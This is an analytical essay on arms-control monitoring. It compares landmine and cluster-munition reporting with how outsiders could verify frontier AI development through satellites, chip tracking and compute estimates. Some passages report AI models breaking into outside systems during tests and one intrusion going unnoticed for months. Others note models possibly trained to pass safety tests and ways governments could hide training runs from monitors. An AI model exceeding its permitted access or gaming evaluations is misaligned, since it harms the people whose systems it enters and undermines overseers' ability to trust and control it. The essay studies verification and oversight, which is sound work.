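Norway excluded Textron from its oil fund more because of the Convention on Cluster Munitions than because of any report. In 2005 the Council on Ethics, which advises the fund, thought the Sensor Fuzed Weapon posed little risk to civilians and did not count it as grounds for exclusion. The convention, adopted in 2008, has a stricter definition. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation* (2008) applied that definition using Textron's own website and a letter in which the company admitted that its weapon did not meet two of the treaty's conditions for an exemption. It cites no NGO report. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Cluster weapons manufacturer excluded from the Government Pension Fund* (2009) announced the exclusion the following January.

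Textron kept making the weapon for more than seven years after that. In 2016, 49 financial institutions still had about $12.4 billion in the company, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*. The filing does not mention investors as a reason. Exclusion lists alone probably would not have ended production.

The reports may still have made Textron's decision to stop making cluster bombs easier. A Barclays analyst told clients that the weapons had limited how many foreign funds could own Textron shares, and that leaving the business could attract more European investors. The research firm Profundo, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Newsletter by Profundo discusses Textron's withdrawal from producing cluster munitions*, cited both the blocked sale and pressure from the financial sector as reasons for the withdrawal. Losing a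 few investors matters less to a company when the weapon is profitable than when hardly anyone is ordering it.

Companies write to get off these lists, which is the clearest sign that they care about them. The Dutch peace organisation PAX had listed Orbital ATK, which made a key component of Textron's bomb, in its yearly report on investment in cluster munitions. In 2017 Orbital ATK told PAX and investors that it had stopped making the component, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. Norges Bank's *Decision to revoke exclusion of company from the Government Pension Fund Global* records that Norway's fund readmitted Raytheon after the company confirmed that it was no longer involved in producing cluster munitions. These letters show that companies want the business of cautious investors, but a company may have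 left the market for other reasons and then sought credit for it.

A country's production can also continue after one company exits. The Norwegian ethics council lifted its objection to South Korea's Hanwha in 2021, according to its list of decisions, but another South Korean contractor was making cluster munitions in 2024. The US Army's 2025 contract went to Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company with no private shareholders who could divest.

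#### The part played by the yearly report

The 2016 edition of the *Cluster Munition Monitor* came out two days after Textron's decision (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2016), so it can't have caused it. Earlier editions helped keep attention on the subject, and many of the same people worked on the Monitor and the investigations in Yemen. But the most important evidence came from field investigators who published during the bombing. A yearly summary would have arrived too late to give the White House an immediate reason to stop a shipment.

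### Governments that knew and went ahead

The United States was sending cluster munitions to Ukraine by July 2023, seven years after it suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia. The danger to civilians from unexploded submunitions was at least as well documented as it had been at the time of the suspension. The political stakes were different because Ukraine was asking for the weapons and intended to use them on its own land.

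The American decision to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024 is even harder to reconcile with the view that documentation restrains governments. The same administration had announced a new prohibition on the weapon two years earlier and almost certainly knew about the harm it causes. American officials explained that Russian infantry was now attacking on foot ahead of armoured vehicles, that the mines would become inert when their batteries ran out, and that Ukraine had promised not to lay them in populated areas.

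These assurances partly answered the humanitarian objection, although they were not a reply to the *Landmine Monitor*. Decades of evidence about old minefields may have affected which mines the United States sent and on what terms, but it did not stop the transfer.

Russia has shown even less concern. Its soldiers' videos of mine-laying suggest that they don't expect disapproval from the people whose opinions they care about. The Monitor can document their conduct in detail but has no obvious influence on it.

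In July 1999, Myanmar's ambassador to the United States wrote to Wareham that the *Landmine Monitor* was "impressive both in its scope and coverage", according to the UNIDIR chapter. But Myanmar's forces have used mines in every year that the Monitor has covered. The government was willing to talk to the researchers, perhaps because it risked nothing by doing so.

The five European withdrawals are the most serious test, because these governments had accepted the ban and attended years of meetings about its purpose. They did not generally dispute that mines harm civilians. When the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, they argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. They also promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war.

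The Monitor's evidence does little to counter that argument because it covers the harm mines do to people, and a government that fears invasion also wants to know whether mines would slow an attacking army. The Monitor's chapters on Ukraine may even have strengthened the case for leaving the treaty, since they show a likely enemy using mines on a huge scale with no treaty to restrain it.

Finland and Poland are two of the four governments that renounced mine production at the Monitor's request. They kept to the ban for years, then withdrew from it when they judged that their security had changed.

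The reports may still have had some effect in Europe. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in the treaty. Other governments may have considered leaving and decided against it to avoid embarrassment. Unlike withdrawals, such decisions usually leave no public record.

### Who responds, and when

Officials who handle declarations and legislation respond most readily, especially when a mistake is easy to check and correct. They need a reason to care about the rater's opinion. With the Landmine Monitor, one reason is that diplomats from other member states read the report and may ask about it. The same officials can do far less when the answer has to come from an army at war.

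Evidence also has more effect when it shows that a government has broken its own promise. The United States was not bound by the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2016, but it had told Congress how Saudi Arabia would use the bombs. Human Rights Watch could compare what happened in Yemen with those terms, which gave American officials a reason to act without accepting the ban.

It helped that people in the United States took up the findings. According to Human Rights Watch, Bob Plain, a local reporter in Providence, began asking Textron about its bombs in Yemen, and his coverage drew in activists from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. Protesters later picketed the company's offices in Wilmington. No comparable movement could form openly around a weapons factory in Russia or Myanmar.

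Companies are most likely to respond to the reports when they have private shareholders, need government approval for their sales and earn little from the weapon, as was the case for Textron in 2016. None of these conditions applies to state-owned manufacturers with a committed military customer, which include some of the producers that the monitors now write about most.

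## What can outsiders observe of a country's frontier AI development?

Outsiders can observe much of the hardware behind frontier AI, often a year or more before anyone uses it, but very little of what a company does with it. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to hold them, and as much electricity as a city uses. Builders, utilities, suppliers and customs offices keep records of these things, and some of those records are public. Training itself is software running on the chips, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about it from photographs.

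### Buildings and power supplies

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks large AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses in satellite photographs: cooling equipment with fans on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a nearby substation. The cooling is especially hard to do without because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

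Photographs can give early warning of a new data centre because they show builders clearing the land. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But analysts usually need to know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Its author also worked on Epoch's project, whose discoveries support this. For example, Epoch's staff found an Amazon site in Mississippi after reading news reports about it. They searched Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

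Heat might reveal a hidden site. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising for finding such sites, although they noted that an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Epoch uses thermal images from drones to learn when a known site has started working and what equipment it has, but a closed country is unlikely to let foreign researchers fly drones over its data centres.

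Power lines can also help outsiders find large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters, which need about as much power as a large data centre. It says that probably no large data centre currently relies on buried lines.

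In the United States, permit documents can reveal a data centre before construction starts. A data centre's diesel generators pollute the air, so it normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments publish these permits online. A permit gives the number and capacity of the generators, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. Outsiders can compare the permit with what the company builds. By April 2025, aerial photographs had revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, although xAI's permits allowed for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

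China publishes much less about its plans. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned computing clusters up to 2030 but left China out for lack of information, and treated their figures for existing Chinese clusters as minimums. Plans do sometimes leak. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Bloomberg reported DeepSeek's plan for a site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia more than a year before the site could open. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

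In a smaller state that wants to attract investors, companies may be more inclined to exaggerate their progress than to hide it. In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers announced a 100-megawatt (MW) site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, which it expected to be working by the third quarter of 2025. A satellite image from the previous day supported the company's claim that work had begun. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April the company had postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026.

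Analysts also have to adjust to local designs. Substations are usually outdoors in the United States but often indoors in China and the United Arab Emirates.

### How Epoch AI turns photographs into numbers

Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. A year later, the database listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone. Epoch estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, though Epoch includes smaller ones in other countries to improve the global balance.

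The analysts start by identifying the type of cooling equipment, counting the units, and measuring or counting the fans. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which gives the IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit for the building implied.

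The analysts next work out which chips the power supplies. Sometimes the company has announced this. Otherwise, they look at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They then divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking, to estimate how many chips the site holds. For many chips, that power is 1.74 times the chip's own power rating.

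Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance. One H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second.

Epoch expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. The evidence is encouraging but limited. Its analysts knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and their model's estimates were nearly exact in both. Where they had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the analysts had adjusted the model to fit these reference cases, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs.

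Misidentifying the equipment can produce a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They can't yet apply the model to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Having more sources to compare helps in estimating a site's power. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Few sites outside the United States have as many documents to compare.

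### A Chinese site, from power to training

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The analysts inferred that one building was working by June 2025, partly from coloured smears over its cooling fans in satellite images. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured trace.

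In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above a second building, where a crane was still standing. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August. The moving fans are good evidence that the cooling system was on, but the parked cars show only that staff were probably there.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site. The analysts used photographs, company disclosures, and a report that the area's server racks were about 76% full. Errors in the disclosures or the report could make the estimate wrong.

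From the site's power, an analyst can estimate how much training it could do in 100 days:

1. Epoch's figures imply that Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Dividing 170 MW by that gives 81,000. Huawei's chips are slower than H100s, so the number of actual chips is higher.
2. At 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 81,000 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second at their peak.
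3. Chips don't run at their peak during training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use 40% as an illustrative average, which leaves 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
4. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the site could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP).

For comparison, Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful models in 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth as much.

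Small changes in the inputs soon add up.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 121 MW | 170 MW | 238 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 58,000 | 81,000 | 198,000 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Training compute in 100 days | 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The low and high figures for power divide and multiply the central estimate by Epoch's factor of 1.4. The high case also assumes the building contains H100s instead of Huawei chips. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100, so the same electricity would support much more computation. The low case uses 20% of peak speed, which is Scher and Thiergart's illustrative figure for chips running a finished model. They suggest a government might slow its training to about that level to disguise it.

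The high estimate is nearly seven times the low one. The true figure is probably closer to the middle, because reaching either extreme would take several errors in the same direction. But the table assumes that all the chips work on the same training run, and photographs can't show whether they do. If only a quarter of the site were training a model in the low case, the low estimate would fall to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high estimate would be 27 times as large. The calculation also assumes 8-bit arithmetic. Training with 16-bit numbers would roughly halve every estimate.

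This uncertainty matters less for some rules than for others. If a treaty limited training to 10²⁵ FLOP, even the lowest estimate would show that Horinger had the capacity to exceed the limit. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an outsider could not tell whether Horinger had that capacity. The estimate would not show in either case that anyone had trained a model above the limit.

Horinger is also only a small part of China's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 66,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Epoch's other estimates suggest that China had nearly two million by the end of that year, and the two sites together account for less than a tenth of that total. Finding the rest by satellite would mean identifying many more sites, some much less conspicuous.

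### Following the chips

An alternative is to count the chips as companies make and sell them. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips, so there are few places to watch. The best public evidence comes from the companies that sell and buy the chips. Epoch AI estimates sales by combining earnings reports, other company disclosures, analysts' research and news stories, as *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes.

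This works best for the United States, where the largest buyers are listed companies that report to shareholders every quarter. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But ownership doesn't show who uses the chips, because most frontier AI developers rent theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The terms for any particular data centre are often secret.

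Sellers' reports are more useful for estimating China's national total than the holdings of individual Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts all mainland buyers into a single category and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch also estimates China's domestic production, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It combined customs records with domestic production and found that about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

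A smaller state usually imports its AI chips, so customs records should in principle give a nearly complete count. But chips can leave the country again. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Differences in how customs offices classify the same goods might explain part of the gap, but probably not a sixfold difference.

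#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a gap about 16 times the capacity of Horinger.

The analysts began with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Journalists also reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

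Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to 530,000, assuming that only about a quarter of all diversion had become known. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each might sell, was 700,000. Epoch combined the two, giving more weight to the first.

The most important and least certain assumption is the share of smuggling that has come to light. The analysts assumed a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but they consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

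Epoch's figure is close to an earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology. This is weaker support than it seems, because both estimates draw on work by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. ChinaTalk built on the center's 2024 estimate, and Epoch used part of the center's method in its own count of dealers.

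Evidence of smuggling also tends to arrive late. A satellite can photograph a data centre during construction, but smuggled chips may have been running for months before a journalist or prosecutor describes how they got there.

#### Rented computing

Epoch's April 2026 smuggling estimate leaves out the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American export controls generally allowed at the time. Renting may be a harder problem for a monitor than smuggling, because the company developing a model can be in one country and all the chips it uses in another.

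The DayOne site at Nusajaya, in Johor, Malaysia, has 473 MW of IT power, nearly three times as much as Horinger, and ranks fifth among the sites Epoch tracks. Photographs can show its cooling units and customs records can show chips entering the country, but neither can show who rents the chips. A count by location would credit the site's computing power to Malaysia even if a foreign company used all of it, and would leave it out of the total for that company's home country.

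### Papers, models and people

Evidence about models usually comes later than evidence about hardware. A technical paper may describe a model's size, the amount of text it learned from, and the chips that trained it. Analysts can then estimate the training compute, commonly as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of pieces of training text. But the developer chooses what to publish. Google's paper on its Gemini model described groups of 4,096 chips but omitted the number of groups. Outsiders estimated 12 to 19 groups, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips.

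When developers let anyone download a model, as several Chinese companies do, outsiders can check its size and test its abilities themselves. Leading American companies more often keep their models on their own computers and sell access, so outsiders can test the models but can't see their size. In a smaller country with only one or two serious developers, a single developer's decision to stop releasing models for download could cut off this source of information entirely.

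Even a detailed claim about how a model was trained can be hard for outsiders to check. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the Chinese company Meituan could, as it claims, have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It draws on technical papers, supply-chain data and public disclosures. Such evidence can show that a claim is plausible, but can't confirm which machines a company used.

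A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if a developer used a forbidden model only for its own research, any wider effects might appear too late to serve as a warning.

People may know about such a project much earlier. Job advertisements can suggest where a company is expanding and what skills it needs, sometimes before a site opens. Contributor lists give a rough idea of how many people could reveal something about a model: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably omit many builders, technicians and suppliers.

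Insiders can reveal what satellite images don't show, such as the purpose of a training run or whether managers ignored a safety test. American insiders can turn to journalists and courts, though some AI companies have reportedly tried to suppress whistleblowers. Chinese insiders face greater risks, but information still gets out. In the leaked transcript that prompted the Tech Buzz China analysis, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's AI systems in detail. A smaller state that depends on foreign engineers and suppliers also risks leaks from people abroad who know about its projects.

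Outsiders cannot count on a leak at the right moment. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be, because a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group. They also expect AI to do more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who know enough to speak out.

### Is this enough without inspections?

Baker and colleagues identify six methods that, if fully developed, could each verify compliance largely on their own: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and other signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They list satellite images and open-source information among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to evade.

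They would use satellite images and open-source evidence mainly to choose suspicious sites for inspectors to visit. They also see some value in forcing a government that cheats to work harder to hide it. For example, a government could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres, and employees there could reveal the project.

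The 2025 draft treaty gives satellites a similar role. It describes them as less precise than on-site inspection but able to reveal major differences between what a government has declared and what it has built. This requires a declaration to compare with the images, and a state outside the treaty would have no duty to provide one.

Scher and Thiergart are more sceptical, and recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. They worry about distributed training, which uses several sites to train one model. Instead of putting 100,000 H100s in one place, a government could put 5,000 in each of 20 places. Each site would need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and could fit inside an existing data centre. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, they think a government determined to cheat could afford it.

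*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly concludes that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the size of site that matters falls. It cites an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Nobody could inspect all of them on suspicion alone, and the estimate excludes a 6 MW site.

Tracking chips is sensible, but evidence from China shows it has the same weakness. Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, because many are faster than an H100. That is enough to fill 93 sites of 5,000 chips each, and the estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

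Monitoring may also work less well under a treaty than it does today. Companies now have little reason to hide their largest data centres, and many advertise them to investors and customers. A legal limit would give some governments a reason to build smaller sites, disguise the cooling and stop publishing permits. Epoch has mostly tested its method on sites whose owners were not trying to deceive anyone.

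Hiding a very large project would still be much harder than hiding a modest one. A government would need more than 220 clusters of 5,000 H100s to match Colossus 2. Each cluster would need power, chips, network connections and maintenance staff, and investigators who found one could look for the others through its suppliers and employees.

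## Could an independent monitor judge AI development by states outside a treaty?

An independent monitor could often judge whether a country outside a treaty has enough computing power to break a limit on AI development, but seldom whether anyone there has done so. The reverse is true for mines and cluster munitions, because their use is much easier to document than an army's stockpiles.

### How AI differs from the three weapons

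| | Mines and cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Deaths and injuries | None from use in war since 1945 | Sometimes from using a model, not from training it |
| Physical remains | Duds, casings, dated markings | Silos, submarines, test sites | Buildings and chips, but no trace of what they computed |
| Witnesses | Villagers, medics, deminers | Officials, soldiers, contractors | Mostly the developer's own staff and suppliers |
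| Forbidden act | Any use or possession | Any use or possession | Not agreed; perhaps training above a limit |
| Time to respond | Years, for a buried mine | Usually years, for a new arsenal | Months, for a training run |

Investigations into mines often start with an injury, but training an AI model injures nobody. Harm may come later, when someone uses the model, and it occasionally reveals a model that outsiders didn't know about. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test that should have stayed inside the company. One of the models involved was "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model*.

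The harm can also stay hidden for months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests, and found three cases. The search missed a break-in from January 2026. Staff identified the missing transcripts only in August, while assembling material for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A monitor without those transcripts would have had to rely on a victim noticing the intrusion and tracing it to Anthropic.

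Physical evidence reveals less about AI development than about landmine use. A mine dug up ten years after a war still has factory markings that can link it to an army. A data centre also lasts, but nothing about the building shows which models its owner trained. Witnesses are also harder to find. People who live beside a minefield learn about it even if the army doesn't want them to, whereas most people who know about a training run work for the developer and could lose their jobs, or worse, for talking.

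Governments have not agreed on what an AI treaty should forbid, but a common proposal is a limit on training compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Regulators use compute as a proxy for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it. Measuring the danger directly would be better, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass the tests.

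Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison. Analysts infer warheads from silos much as Epoch AI infers chips from cooling fans. But most nuclear-armed governments admit to having the weapons, and a monitor judging possession doesn't need an accurate count, since a single warhead is enough to fail the test. A limit on compute is harder to judge, because a rough estimate may not show whether a state is above or below it.

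Yearly reports may also be too slow for monitoring AI development. The Landmine Monitor published its casualty figures for January 2024 in December 2025, and they lost little of their value through the delay. By the central estimate, Huawei's Horinger data centre could perform 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so a developer there could finish three training runs of that size between one yearly report and the next.

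Even invited reviewers take months to report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

Late evidence can still expose a false statement and make the next one less believable. But nobody can reliably recall a model that other people have copied, whereas a government can clear a minefield years after finding it. The monitor is most likely to give an early warning during construction, which takes much longer than training.

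### What stays unseen

#### The use of a data centre

Outsiders can't tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, and running a model can take very little computing. In August 2026 OpenAI published new results on ten hard problems. An internal version of Astra, its next major model at the time, found the solutions using computing worth roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Satellite images and electricity records would not reveal work on that scale.

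#### Unreleased models

A larger disclosure followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and some researchers objected that it was closed.

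The proofs OpenAI published are strong evidence of its model's ability, because mathematicians anywhere can check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, but that hardly affects the overall result. But a proof doesn't show how much compute the model's training used or when it ended, and outsiders learned what the model could do only when OpenAI chose to tell them. A company has reason to publish because it wants to impress customers and investors, but a government that wanted an advantage over its rivals might never do so.

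#### What companies leave out

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows that public evidence can mislead. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But the internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

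A monitor that saw only the public report would therefore have rated Anthropic's monitoring too highly. This is one case at one company, but the bias is likely to be common, since developers decide what to leave out of their public reports. Anthropic also volunteered its internal report, and a government outside a treaty would have no reason to be as open.

More access doesn't fully solve the problem, because the public may still not see what the reviewers saw. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff examined extensive internal data. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means readers must take the conclusions on trust.

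#### Better algorithms

A fixed compute limit restricts AI performance less as developers learn to get the same results from less computing. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another study that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

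These figures are for the cost of running models, which also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins. They don't show how fast the compute needed for training is falling. But even a much slower decline would soon undermine a limit. Suppose that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year:

| | FLOP needed | Time on 5,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | About 290 days |
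| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | About 97 days |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 32 days |

The times assume the same chip speed and 40% utilisation as the central estimate for Horinger. A site of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, so within a year or two a dangerous training run could move from a site that satellites can easily find to one that they probably can't.

Belfield expects regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it affects only a few of the largest systems. That makes sense if the purpose is to keep scrutiny on the leading developers. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a certain level of ability would have to lower the threshold instead, which would make many more sites worth watching. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the whole case for governing AI through compute.

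Developers can also get more from their hardware without training anything. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. An estimate of a country's capacity in H100-equivalents would miss part of the growth in agent capacity. Data centres matter even less once developers release a model for anyone to download. The best models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

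#### Secret state projects

Much of the public evidence about AI exists because companies answer to shareholders, customers and local regulators. A government laboratory may answer to none of them, and its government can classify contracts and staff lists. Foreign intelligence agencies may know about the laboratory's work, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties would struggle to check the agencies' claims. A monitor would then have to ignore a claim or publish something it could not confirm. Nuclear researchers have faced a similar choice over the American allegation that China conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020.

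### How much should a report change anyone's mind?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has a large AI site it has not disclosed. If the site exists, the monitor has a 60% chance of detecting it. If there is no such site, the monitor has a 5% chance of reporting one by mistake. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates for AI.

Out of 1,000 countries in this position, 100 would have an undisclosed site. The monitor would report 60 of them and miss 40. Of the 900 countries without one, it would wrongly accuse 45 and say nothing about 855. That makes 105 reports, of which 60 are correct, and 895 cases of silence, of which 40 are wrong:

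- Probability of a site after a report: 60 ÷ 105 ≈ 57%
- Probability of a site after silence: 40 ÷ 895 ≈ 4.5%

When the monitor works as designed, a report therefore raises the probability from 10% to 57%, and silence lowers it only to 4.5%. A report is enough to justify asking the government for an explanation, but not enough to treat the site's existence as a fact.

| Chance of detecting a real site | False-alarm rate | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
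|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 1% | 87% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |

Cutting false alarms makes a monitor's report much more believable, but it barely changes how much we can infer when the monitor reports nothing. The monitor has to get better at finding sites before a lack of reports is reassuring. The last row may be the most realistic for small sites, and in that case a lack of reports is almost no evidence that there are no sites.

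A second report from another group, with the same error rates, would raise the probability from 57% to 94% if the two groups made their mistakes independently. They often don't, as with the two estimates of chip smuggling into China that drew on the same think tank's work. A second year without a report isn't independent of the first either, since whatever concealed a site the first time will probably still conceal it.

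The example also covers only whether the site exists. If half of all undisclosed sites were training models above the treaty's limit, a report would imply a 29% chance that there was a site exceeding that limit.

### What an AI monitor could look like

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor is a useful model because it already grades governments that never accepted the rules. An AI monitor could similarly rate each government's conduct as "compatible" or "not compatible" with the text of a treaty, even if the government had not joined. Most countries would be easy to assess because they have too few advanced chips to train a frontier model, so the monitor could spend nearly all its time on a handful of governments.

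An independent AI monitor would need to adapt the nuclear method, which gives a government a clean grade when researchers find no public evidence against it. With AI, finding no evidence is such a weak sign of good conduct that the monitor should add a third label, "not assessable", and use it often. It should also avoid the nuclear researchers' "of concern" label for capacity alone, because almost every large data centre has legitimate uses and a label that applied to all of them would be uninformative.

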